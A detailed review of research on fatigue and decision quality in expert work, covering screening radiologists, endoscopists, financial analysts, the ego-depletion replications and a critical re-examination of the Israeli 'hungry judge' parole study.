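A larger set of records does show a small fall in the hit rate. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme. They counted a gap of 15 minutes as a break and estimated performance at each position, adjusting for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from their rates.

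| Position since last break | Hit rate | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Over almost 300 cases, the Norwegian radiologists' ability to tell cancers from non-cancers (d′) hardly changed, while their threshold for flagging a case (c) more than doubled. They missed more cancers late in a session mainly because they required more evidence before flagging one.

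The Norwegian and English estimates are close, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the Norwegian result as partly in contrast with theirs. Correct detections in Norway fell by 10%, from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the 10th case to 3.6 at the 200th, and the English estimate implies a fall of 8%. The Norwegian interval is narrower, so a similar fall is statistically significant there.

Every hit rate in the Norwegian data is too high, because a radiologist's miss counted only if the other radiologist flagged the woman, which leaves out cancers that both overlooked. Cancers also clustered at the start of sessions. The first three cases after a break yielded 7.2 correct detections per 1,000 readings, compared with 3.8 after the 66th case. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, which the next radiologist then read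 first. The raw hit rate drops from 93.2% to 83.7%, but attributing this drop to fatigue would overstate the decline several times over. The researchers therefore excluded the first three positions from their adjusted estimates, but the early cancers were still missing from the rest of each session.

### Test sets with known answers

Researchers can be sure which readings are correct if they give radiologists images whose answers are already known. These sets contain far more abnormal cases than a clinic sees, and no patient depends on the result. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) combined six such studies into five datasets and estimated how performance changed between the start and end of one sitting.

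| Images | Cases per sitting | Change in hit rate (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | +27* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 |
| Chest CT scans, shown at a fixed speed | 100 | −41* | +3 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Specificity rose in all five datasets, which fits the pattern from screening. The hit rate fell significantly only in the two sets of 100 cases.

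The CT scans stand out for a rise in confident misses. Each scan consisted of 20 slices through the chest, shown scrolling at a set speed while the radiologist looked for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. Among scans that contained a nodule, the share that readers rated as certainly clear rose from 10% in the first 25 cases to 41% in the last 25. A slightly stricter criterion would mostly have lowered readers' confidence in nodules they had noticed, so this rise suggests that they often failed to notice the nodule at all.

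None of the original researchers set out to study change within a sitting. Most used only a few case orders, so harder cases could have come late by chance. For the bone X-rays, the easier half always came first, and the estimate of 27 points depends on a statistical correction for that. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

### After a day's work

In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees read 60 bone X-ray examinations, half of them with a fracture, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen fracture case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The area fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852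 after it, so the share of such pairs that readers ranked wrongly rose from 11.5% to about 15%.

A stricter criterion cannot explain this fall, because the measure uses readers' confidence ratings rather than a single cutoff. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the ROC areas correspond to a d′ of 1.70 before work and 1.48 after. HealthExec's *JACR*, a news report on the experiment, reports that extra false alarms and missed fractures contributed equally to the loss, and that reading time did not change. In the screening data, however, both false alarms and reading time fell.

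Within a single sitting, these readers became better at recognising normal bones, but after a full day they were worse at the task as a whole. The two results are compatible because they concern different timescales. The experiment cannot separate the effects of being awake longer, having worked for about eight hours, and reading in the late afternoon. It does rule out differences in skill or case mix, since each reader saw the same 60 examinations both times.

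Eye fatigue may also be partly responsible. After work, the readers focused less accurately and reported more eye strain, less energy and more sleepiness, but their motivation did not fall significantly. According to the review *Fatigue in radiology*, the researchers did not directly test whether performance was related to the fatigue they measured. Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, report a similar loss of accuracy in detecting lung nodules after a working day, again with no change in search time.

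Results from routine practice are harder to interpret. The largest study, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018), examined a year of work at a teleradiology practice, where radiologists interpret scans sent from elsewhere. Reviewers found 4,294 major errors in 2,922,377 examinations, or 0.15%. Errors occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

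The volume figures are about what one would expect if the risk of error per examination never changed, so they are not strong evidence that busy radiologists make more mistakes per examination. At constant risk, a shift with twice as many examinations has about twice the chance of containing an error, so shifts selected for containing one will be busier than average. Their expected volume is the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.24, this gives 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6, or about 121 examinations, close to the observed 119.

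The peak in errors after ten hours could reflect fatigue, but it could also occur at a constant error rate if radiologists read more scans late in a shift. Checking this requires dividing the errors in each hour by the number of examinations read in that hour. Long shifts may also take place at different times from short ones and cover different kinds of patients. Health Imaging notes that the practice probably handled more overnight and urgent cases than usual, in quieter surroundings than a hospital.

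Comparing examinations instead of shifts avoids the problem with volume. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study of brain and spine imaging in which researchers matched each examination that contained an error with up to two correct ones of the same type, read by the same radiologist. Busy shifts then contribute more examinations to both groups, but errors were still more common on higher-volume shifts. This is better evidence that volume matters, although busy shifts may also bring harder cases or more interruptions.

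Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, found no significant difference in the interpretation of bone X-rays by time of day. In a correction, they report that 18% of missed diagnoses occurred between three and five in the afternoon and attribute this to fatigue. The figure supports that explanation only if less than 18% of the X-rays were read in those two hours, and the share may well have been just as high.

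### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

Endoscopists search for more common targets. In a colonoscopy, they pass a camera through the large bowel and remove suspicious growths. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a benign growth that can turn into cancer, and a pathologist confirms the diagnosis under a microscope. Screening programmes commonly expect a rate of at least 25%.

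The adenoma detection rate counts successes but not misses, because nobody knows how many adenomas remain in the bowel. A falling rate can show a decline in the endoscopist's performance only if patients examined late in the day had as many adenomas as those examined early. An examination that finds one of five adenomas also counts as a full success. Because the rate leaves out false alarms, it cannot show whether a fall comes from a loss of d′, a stricter criterion or lapses.

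Comparisons of morning and afternoon colonoscopies disagree on whether the rate at which endoscopists find growths falls later in the day. Even a consistent fall could have causes other than fatigue. Patients' bowels may be less clean in the afternoon, depending on when they took the laxative, which makes growths harder to see. An endoscopist who is running late may also withdraw the camera faster.

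Half-day blocks help to separate these causes, because the endoscopist who takes over for the afternoon has only just started work. If the rate still falls in the afternoon, that suggests the patients or the time of day are responsible. If it falls only when the same endoscopist works all day, accumulated work is a better explanation. A patient's position in the queue helps in a similar way, because the third patient of a block may arrive at ten in the morning or three in the afternoon.

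Some hospitals now use AI systems that mark possible growths on the live video, which could help explain any afternoon decline in detection rates. The system can mark only what the camera shows, so if using it removed the decline, endoscopists had probably been overlooking visible growths. If the decline remained, the more likely cause would be a poorly cleaned bowel or a hurried examination that left parts of the lining unseen.

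### Why experts may escape the laboratory pattern

The most obvious difference between a screening clinic and Mackworth's laboratory is self-pacing. A skip of the pointer was over in a second, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided. The large fall with CT scans shown at a fixed speed supports the idea that self-pacing limits the decline, though those cases also contained the most images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite similar evidence from 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of their images. Their detection of simulated threats declined little over time when the workload was low or medium, but did decline when it was high.

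The English readers spent a quarter less time per case by the end, so self-pacing does not seem to work by letting tired readers take longer over each case. In Norway the median time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that this faster reading accounted for 17% of the change in correct detections. Self-pacing may instead let readers spend longer on the few images that need it.

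Informal pauses could have a similar effect. A reader who looks out of the window for two minutes or answers a colleague's question has rested, but neither the English nor the Norwegian researchers would have counted this as a break. The English results were much the same when the researchers set the minimum break at 10 minutes instead of 20, but neither set of records shows shorter pauses. Studies that recorded when readers looked away from the screen could test this explanation.

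Expertise alone gives little protection. Everyone in the CT experiment was a radiologist or a radiologist in training, and experience made no significant difference. With the bone X-rays, experienced readers improved slightly more over the sitting than trainees. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports on a study in which fatigue may have affected radiologists differently depending on their experience as they read a newer breast scan that produces hundreds of images. Experts may instead differ from laboratory volunteers in what is at stake for them, since radiologists are known to perform differently on test sets than in the clinic.

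**A shift of criterion** has the best support, and it implies that the experts partly followed the laboratory pattern. Recent experiments with psychometric curves also found a stricter criterion and little or no loss of d′. The consequences differ in screening because readers start with a very low threshold. In England they recall several healthy women for each one with cancer, so when they become stricter, most of the women they stop recalling are healthy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same shift led readers in Norway to miss more cancers because they started from a different threshold.

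The reason the criterion moves is less clear. Volunteers in a laboratory may become stricter as they learn how rare the targets are, but English readers examine images from at least 5,000 women a year and already know that targets are rare. A long run of normal images might still make them less likely to expect an abnormality in the next one. In the multiple-decision model, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues borrow from research on rare targets, people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence and stop searching sooner, which would explain why recalls and reading time fell together.

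Time away from the screen partly reverses the fall in recall rates. Readers in England initially recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours off and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, compared with 3.2% by the 200th case. Breaks therefore increased false alarms, but perhaps also helped readers catch a few cancers they would otherwise have missed.

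## Decision fatigue: the claim and the theory behind it

English mammogram readers recalled fewer women the longer they worked without a break. A stricter criterion for recall would explain this, but so might decision fatigue, if clearing a woman takes less effort than recalling her. Almost any change over a working day can look like decision fatigue unless the term is defined so that evidence could rule it out.

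### A definition that can fail

A person shows decision fatigue if they choose the easier or default option more often as they make more decisions on comparable cases, and if rest reverses the change. If choices change with the hour but not with the number of decisions, the time of day is a better explanation. If the more urgent cases come later, they may explain the change. Researchers also have to name the easier or default option before they look at the results. For a parole board it is fairly clearly refusal, which leaves the prisoner in prison, but a doctor deciding whether to order a test could find either choice easier.

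Several other changes can look like decision fatigue. Vigilance decrement can occur in someone who watches a screen and rarely has to make a decision. Boredom comes from monotony, so more interesting cases should relieve it even without rest. People who learn to decide faster also spend less time on later cases, but their decisions need not get worse, and they are still fast after a night's sleep.

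The effect of running late is hard to separate from decision fatigue. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 40% of patients with coughs at nine in the morning and to 50% at five in the afternoon, when the clinic is 40 minutes behind schedule. Writing a prescription takes one minute, while explaining why the patient does not need one takes five. By five o'clock the doctor has made many decisions and chooses the quick option more often, which looks like decision fatigue. But a colleague who had just started work might do the same to catch up.

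A 20-minute break would help distinguish fatigue from delay, because it rests the doctor but puts the clinic further behind. If prescribing falls after the break, fatigue is the better explanation, and if it rises, delay is. Researchers who have only records can compare afternoons when the clinic ran on time with afternoons when it ran late, provided the records show when each visit actually began. The distinction matters because a rested doctor who is still 40 minutes behind may keep overprescribing.

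### Ego depletion and the two-task experiment

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, a theory Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. They proposed that self-control, which includes resisting impulses and overriding habits, draws on a limited resource. People who have just used self-control should therefore have less of it for the next task, much as a muscle is weaker after exercise.

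The theory applies to decisions only if choosing uses up the same resource. *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2018) describes four laboratory studies from 2008 that tested this. People who had chosen among consumer goods or college courses gave up sooner on later tasks, procrastinated more and did less arithmetic, with more mistakes, than people who had only thought about the same options. These studies measured self-control after choosing, but did not test whether people who had made many choices moved towards default options.

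Most experiments on ego depletion use two tasks in a row. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) used two typical versions in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. In one, everyone spent seven minutes crossing out every letter "e" on a page of text. For the next eight minutes, half of them kept doing this on a new page. The other half had to leave some e's alone, depending on whether a vowel came before or after the letter, so they had to resist the habit they had just formed.

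Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the three figures were impossible to trace this way, and people could ring a bell when they wanted to stop. If resisting the habit had used up self-control, the people who had resisted it should have stopped sooner and made fewer attempts.

In the other version, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid any word containing the letters A or N. They then estimated quantities they were unlikely to know, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

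### The replications

A 2010 meta-analysis of the published experiments found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With an effect this size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Later meta-analyses cast doubt on the size of the effect and found signs of bias in the literature.

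In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same two-task experiment with 2,141 people. The standardized effect size was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51% of the time.

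Baumeister and Vohs replied that the replication had used an unusual task, and critics objected that the task might have been too weak to tire anyone. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* agreed that researchers had used this task less than earlier ones, but doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it if the results had been positive. Hagger and Chatzisarantis themselves still believed ego depletion was real, according to Hirshleifer and colleagues.

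The 2021 experiment was Vohs's own attempt to meet these objections. Specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, but the preregistered rules excluded about 30% of them, mostly because they made errors on the letter task, were not native speakers or used a phone. Among the remaining participants, the effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30, as the researchers had expected.

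With nobody excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) also found a small effect among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, 0.10, or 0.16 without people who might have answered at random. It used a different pair of tasks, the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour) and the antisaccade task (looking away from a flash). These results suggest that the effect is either absent or much smaller than the early literature implied.

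Vohs and colleagues' experiment only partly answers the objection about weak tasks. People rated the harder first task at 4.5 out of 7 for effort and difficulty, compared with 2.6 for the easier one, so the two groups clearly had different experiences. But they differed much less in how tired they felt, at 3.3 and 2.9. A defender of the theory could say that nobody was tired enough for a fair test. However, many of the original findings also came from short tasks like these, so the same objection would apply to them.

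The two versions also provide little evidence that more effort leads to more depletion. The gap in reported effort was far larger for the writing task than for the task of crossing out letters, but the effect on later performance was smaller (0.01 versus 0.12). The comparison is rough because the second tasks also differed, and neither effect was statistically significant.

Vohs and colleagues did find a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue. However, they had not planned this test, and people rated their fatigue after the second task, so struggling with that task may have made some of them feel more tired.

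### Decision fatigue without ego depletion

Decision fatigue is a claim about what people choose, and ego depletion is one explanation for those choices. People might fall back on easy options even if no resource runs out, because they are saving effort for later or becoming less willing to exert it, as in the opportunity cost theory of vigilance. The replications also measured persistence and estimation after a few minutes of effort, not the choices of someone who has decided cases all day.

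Some field studies find a shift towards defaults. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite an experiment by Levav and colleagues in which people choosing the features of a new car accepted the default more often if they began with features that offered many options rather than few. In another study, voters who faced more decisions before reaching a given contest on the ballot were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. Neither finding requires a depletable resource to explain it or shows that rest would reverse the change.

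The failed replications still weaken the case for decision fatigue, because they remove the main theoretical reason to expect it. A researcher who finds that approvals fall through the day can't assume a known mechanism is the cause and has to rule out other explanations directly. These experiments don't give better support to loss of motivation as the mechanism, since the two groups in Vohs and colleagues' study reported about equal motivation for the second task.

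### Analysts' earnings forecasts

Most studies of decision fatigue at work can show that choices changed but not that they got worse. Studies of financial analysts are an exception. Analysts predict companies' earnings per share a year ahead, so researchers can later compare each forecast with the actual figure. Several analysts usually cover the same company, so researchers can also compare their forecasts to see whether that company was hard to predict.

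Hirshleifer and colleagues studied 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015. For each one, they compared the analyst's error with the median error of analysts covering the same company, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of those analysts' errors. They then tested whether accuracy fell as an analyst issued more forecasts in a day.

Analysts' forecasts became less accurate over the course of a day, but most of the fall in the raw data came from differences between analysts and between days. Comparing forecasts by the same analyst on the same day shrank the estimated effect by 70%. The remaining effect implies that the second forecast of the day is less accurate than the first by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the fifth by about 0.11.

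Jiao (2022), in *Managing Decision Fatigue*, extended the data to 2019, for a total of 605,835 forecasts. The estimated effect was less than half as large, at about 0.02 standard deviations for the second forecast and 0.05 for the fifth. Jiao used the same database and much the same method, so this is not an independent replication. Analysts issued only one forecast on most of the days covered, which leaves about 222,000 forecasts that can be used to measure change within a day.

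Analysts also turned more often to an easy answer, which was to repeat their previous figure. The share of forecasts that did so rose from 57% for the first forecast of the day to 90% for the fifth and later ones. This is close to a pure default option, and Hirshleifer and colleagues found the same tendency within a single analyst's day. But an analyst who reviews a whole industry may start with the one company that has news and then confirm the old figures for the rest, which would produce the same pattern without fatigue.

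The main weakness of both studies is that analysts choose the order of their forecasts. Jiao found that they tend to start with the companies that matter most to their careers, such as large, heavily traded ones. Earlier research had found that analysts forecast these companies more accurately, apparently because they put more work into them. Accuracy would then fall through the day even without fatigue. Comparing analysts with each other doesn't fully solve this, because a company important to one analyst is important to only about a third of the others who cover it.

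Hirshleifer and colleagues partly address the problem by allowing for each analyst's usual accuracy on each company in each year. Accuracy still fell with the number of earlier forecasts. They acknowledge that analysts might start each day with the company they happen to know most about. The results hardly changed when they left out forecasts made just after an earnings announcement, the most obvious source of fresh information.

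Jiao interprets the ordering as a response to fatigue, with analysts doing their most important work while they are fresh. Analysts who did this more consistently were no more accurate on average, but they were more likely to move to a prestigious firm.

These studies are better than most at separating the number of decisions from the time of day. Hirshleifer and colleagues controlled for the hour, and their main results held for morning and afternoon forecasts separately. But the studies can't separate the number of decisions from time on task, because a single note to investors can take a few hours to write. Neither study tested whether a break restored accuracy. The evidence therefore supports a small decline over a few demanding judgments, which may or may not resemble the effect of several hundred quick ones.

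### How researchers use the term

Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, searched three databases and selected 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare. They define decision fatigue as a decline in the quality of decisions after a long period of deciding, but many of the articles did not measure that decline. For one article, researchers interviewed 14 nurses about their experience of decision fatigue, and for others, healthcare workers, librarians or parents filled in questionnaires about how they felt. A questionnaire can show that people feel worn out by decisions, but not that their choices have changed.

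Among the studies that recorded choices, changes in opposite directions count as decision fatigue. The review includes doctors who prescribed more antibiotics later in a session, clinicians who ordered fewer prostate cancer tests, and surgeons who scheduled fewer operations. Each of these could be the easier option in its setting. But if researchers decide which option is easier after seeing the results, both more and less treatment will confirm the theory.

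The review lists ten causes of decision fatigue, including time of day, workload, uncertainty, responsibility and a weak organisational culture. Several of these could change decisions without any fatigue. An uncertain doctor may order more tests even at nine in the morning, and a heavy workload can make a clinic run late.

Choudhury and Saravanan's list barely reflects the evidence against the claim. They count lack of breaks as a cause, partly because nurses became more conservative the longer they went without a break and loan approvals recovered after lunch. Yet in a study of 39,157 court cases, judges granted pretrial release at the same rate before and after a meal. Choudhury and Saravanan report this result but still include the study among those that link decision fatigue to breaks. They treat a study of emergency physicians even less consistently. They report in the text that the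 time within a shift had no effect on the physicians' decisions, but in their table they say the same study found a fall in CT scans as the shift went on, and they class it as evidence of ineffective decision-making.

The number of articles also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because two of the five finance studies overlap: the one by Hirshleifer and colleagues and the one by Jiao.

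## The parole-judge study, premise by premise

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue outside the laboratory comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported that judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the approval rate returned to about 65%.

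The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges presided over two parole boards, which handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Seventy-eight percent of the rulings were on parole itself, and the rest were on changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack break, which averaged 38 minutes, and a lunch break, which averaged 57, divided the day into three sessions. The judge chose when to take each break.

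Approvals fell within sessions even after Danziger and colleagues allowed for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. All eight judges approved more requests at the start of a session than at the end. The number of cases heard and the minutes worked since the last break each predicted refusals, but when the researchers analysed them together, only the number of cases did. They took this as a hint that making decisions tired the judges more than time did. The evidence for this is weak because the two measures rose together (correlation 0.72).

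Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had drained the judges, who then fell back on refusing. They acknowledged that they had not measured mental fatigue directly. Their explanation depends on five premises:

1. The order of the cases has nothing to do with their merits.
2. Nothing else, such as the way judges time their breaks, links a case's position to its outcome.
3. Fatigue could plausibly have an effect this large.
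4. Refusing a request is easier than granting it.
5. Approvals recover because the judge has rested or eaten.

### The order of the cases

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, suspected from the start that the judges had arranged their cases without the researchers realizing it. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary, according to Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011).

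Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three attorneys and a parole judge, and collected another 227 decisions. They reported that the boards grouped cases by prison and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Approvals could therefore fall before a break simply because more of the remaining prisoners had no lawyer.

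This would explain only part of the original result. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, those success rates would produce a drop of 20 percentage points, about a third of the drop in the famous graph.

Danziger and colleagues had already argued that nobody could have arranged the order to suit the breaks. Lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, and judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. The first three and last three cases in a session also had similar recorded merits. About 98% of prisoners in both groups had a rehabilitation programme, and both groups averaged about 1.9 previous imprisonments. The early prisoners had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have made approval less likely. In a published reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, Danziger and colleagues reported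 new analyses and maintained that legally irrelevant factors influenced the rulings.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test in the same setting, using 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The approval rate again fell within sessions, but only from about 60% to 30%.

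Meier and colleagues found that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, but found no clear imbalance in the other 11 characteristics they checked. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the others, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two suggests that lawyers account for only about three points of the difference in parole rates between early and late cases.

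There are still reasons to doubt that the order was random. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues write that, according to officials, the Israel Prison Service set the order randomly, though late vans and lawyers sometimes disrupted it. About 60% of the prisoners in the newer data had no lawyer, so a lawyer's arrival could not have determined their place in the order.

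The reoffending results raise another doubt. A prisoner's chance of returning to prison rose by about one percentage point with each later position in a session. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the refusals, arguing that early release helps prisoners stay out of trouble. But their main estimate implies that parole lowered a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, when only 42% of all prisoners in the data returned. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points to more than 100. It could be too high because prisoners heard later were worse risks in ways the files did not record, in which case judges may have had good reason to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues argue against this because their estimates barely changed when they accounted for the recorded differences.

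### The timing of breaks

Even if cases come in random order, the way judges time their breaks could make approvals fall. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated judges who never tire. Collins explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* that favourable rulings in the simulation take longer than unfavourable ones, and that the judge takes a break instead of starting a case that seems too long for the time left. Approvals in the simulation fell about as much as in the original study.

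Suppose half of all requests deserve approval and the cases come in random order. An approval takes seven minutes and a refusal takes five, close to the real averages of 7.4 and 5.2. The judge plans to work for 20 minutes and can tell how long the next case will take. If that case would run past the 20 minutes, the judge takes a break first and hears it right afterwards.

The first two cases always fit. In a quarter of sessions both are approvals, which leaves six minutes, enough for a refusal but not another approval. The third case is therefore an approval in three-eighths of sessions and a refusal in half, and in the remaining eighth the judge stops after two cases. Approvals thus make up 43% of the third cases heard. A fourth case fits only if all four are refusals. The cases left for the next session are more often approvals, because approvals are less likely to fit.

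| Position in session | Approved in the first session | Approved in the session after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 59% |
| 2nd | 50% | 50% |
| 3rd | 43% | 41% |
| 4th | 0% | 0% |

Approvals drop to zero and recover after the break, although the judge is never tired and decides every request on its merits. Only about one session in 16 reaches a fourth case, so the most dramatic point on the graph comes from very few rulings. If sessions varied in length, as they did in Israel, the shortage of approvals near the end would be spread over more positions, so the decline would look more gradual.

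The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that the length of a case depends entirely on its outcome. In the real data, approvals and refusals both varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of about five minutes. A judge who avoided long cases would therefore have put off many refusals too.

The explanation also requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but they received its details only when the prisoner appeared. A glance at the next file might have been enough, though there is no direct evidence that judges took one. Collins was never convinced by the scheduling explanation. Mind Hacks' *Rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) takes the middle position that the simulation does not settle the matter but should make people less confident about what the graph shows.

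Meier and colleagues tested several of Glöckner's predictions. If scheduling caused the decline, leaving out the first few or last few cases of each session should almost eliminate it. Leaving out the first three or the last three made the decline smaller, but it remained. Leaving out the last five minutes made little difference. These results suggest that scheduling is not the main cause in the newer data, though it may contribute.

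Another of their tests is less informative. They found that early cases in a session did not take longer than later ones, although Glöckner's explanation implies that they should. But the approval rate in their data fell by only about 1.4 percentage points per position. If approvals take two minutes longer than refusals, that decline would shorten the average case by only about 0.03 minutes per position. The standard error of their estimate was 0.16 minutes, so they could easily have missed a change that small.

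Glöckner's explanation also predicts that approvals depend more on the number of cases heard than on the minutes worked. Danziger and colleagues found this in 2011 and took it as a sign that judges tire from making decisions. The finding fits both explanations, so it does not favour fatigue. In the newer data, Meier and colleagues found that minutes worked also predicted refusals when used in place of case position.

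### The size of the fall

In Nautilus' *Impossibly hungry judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to cause. He thinks psychologists should stop teaching and citing the finding.

A fall in approvals from 65% to 5% means the odds of approval are 35 times higher at the start of a session than at the end. On the scale that researchers use for ego depletion, this is an effect of about 2.0, compared with 0.62 in the early published experiments and 0.10 or less in the large replications. It would be surprising if a few hours of ordinary work had an effect on experienced judges several times larger than the most favourable laboratory estimate.

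People who worked at the hearings had not noticed the pattern either. Danziger and colleagues asked 23 lawyers what influences parole decisions, and none mentioned a case's place in the order. They also asked 16 board members to choose among three descriptions of how approvals might change during a session. Fifteen chose "no relation", one chose an increase, and none chose the decline the researchers had found.

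Danziger and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed the fall because it was usually smaller than in their graph, which includes the first 95% of cases in each session. With only the first 80%, approvals fell by about 45 percentage points. The table shows how much the size of the effect depends on the data. Its figures are approximate and assume that approvals start at 65% in both versions of the original data.

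| Data | Fall in approvals | Ratio of odds | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, first 95% of cases | 65% to 5% | 35 | 2.0 |
| Original study, first 80% of cases | 65% to 20% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Newer data from the same setting | 60% to 30% | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Lakens's argument is persuasive against the claim that fatigue caused all of the original fall, but it does not rule out a smaller fatigue effect that other factors made look larger. In the newer data, with controls for the prisoner, the judge and the presence of a lawyer, the tenth prisoner's chance of parole in a session was about 12 percentage points lower than the first's. A busy board could overlook a difference of that size, even though it matters to the prisoner.

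### Refusal as the easy option

Danziger and colleagues thought refusal was easier than approval because approvals took about two minutes longer and had longer written verdicts, averaging 90 words compared with 47 for refusals.

These are reasonable grounds, but the scheduling explanation also depends on approvals taking longer. A larger difference in effort would make both explanations more plausible.

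Nearly half of the "refusals", and almost a third of all rulings, were decisions to look at the case again, on average about a month later. Deferring a case may save effort that day, but it means another hearing later. A judge may also have to defer a case if the papers are incomplete. *Long Road to Freedom*, a study of Israeli parole boards based on observation and interviews, identifies repeated postponements and late documents as the main causes of delayed release. If incomplete cases tended to come late in a session, deferrals would increase even without fatigue.

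Postponements cannot explain the whole decline, because Meier and colleagues still found one after excluding postponed cases from their main analysis. But postponements did become more common later in a session, so counting them as refusals makes the decline steeper.

The order of approvals and refusals is harder to reconcile with fatigue. If approvals take more effort, a judge who has just granted several requests should be more inclined to refuse the next one. The opposite happened in both data sets. Danziger and colleagues found that judges who had approved a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to approve the next. They rightly took this as evidence against the idea that judges stop approving once they have filled a daily quota, but it could also mean that strong cases tended to come together, as they might if the boards grouped prisoners by prison. Meier and colleagues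 report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the original data in 2017. Those researchers reproduced the main decline but concluded that the pattern did not fully fit their model of judges falling back on the status quo.

### Rest, food or a new group of prisoners

Danziger and colleagues did not claim that food restores approvals, although the finding's popular name, the "hungry judge effect", implies it. Every break in their data was for a meal, so they could not separate eating from resting, and they did not measure the judges' mood.

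The recovery after a break may not depend on the judge's condition. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's account suggests that a board finishes with one prison before a break and starts on another afterwards. If so, the cases after the break come from a new group of prisoners, with those who have lawyers near the front. Under Glöckner's explanation, the judge puts off long cases until after the break.

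The length of the breaks could help distinguish these explanations. The morning break lasted from 6 to 106 minutes. If rest restores approvals, they should recover more after longer breaks. If the cause is a new group of prisoners, the length of the break should make no difference. But the judges chose how long to break, so a fair comparison would have to account for why some breaks were short. Separating food from rest would require breaks without a meal, or meals eaten while hearings continued.

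### Evidence from other courts

Rachlinski said in 2011 he wanted to see a similar result from another group of judges before believing the finding was of general importance. The newer Israeli data only partly meet that request because they come from the same setting.

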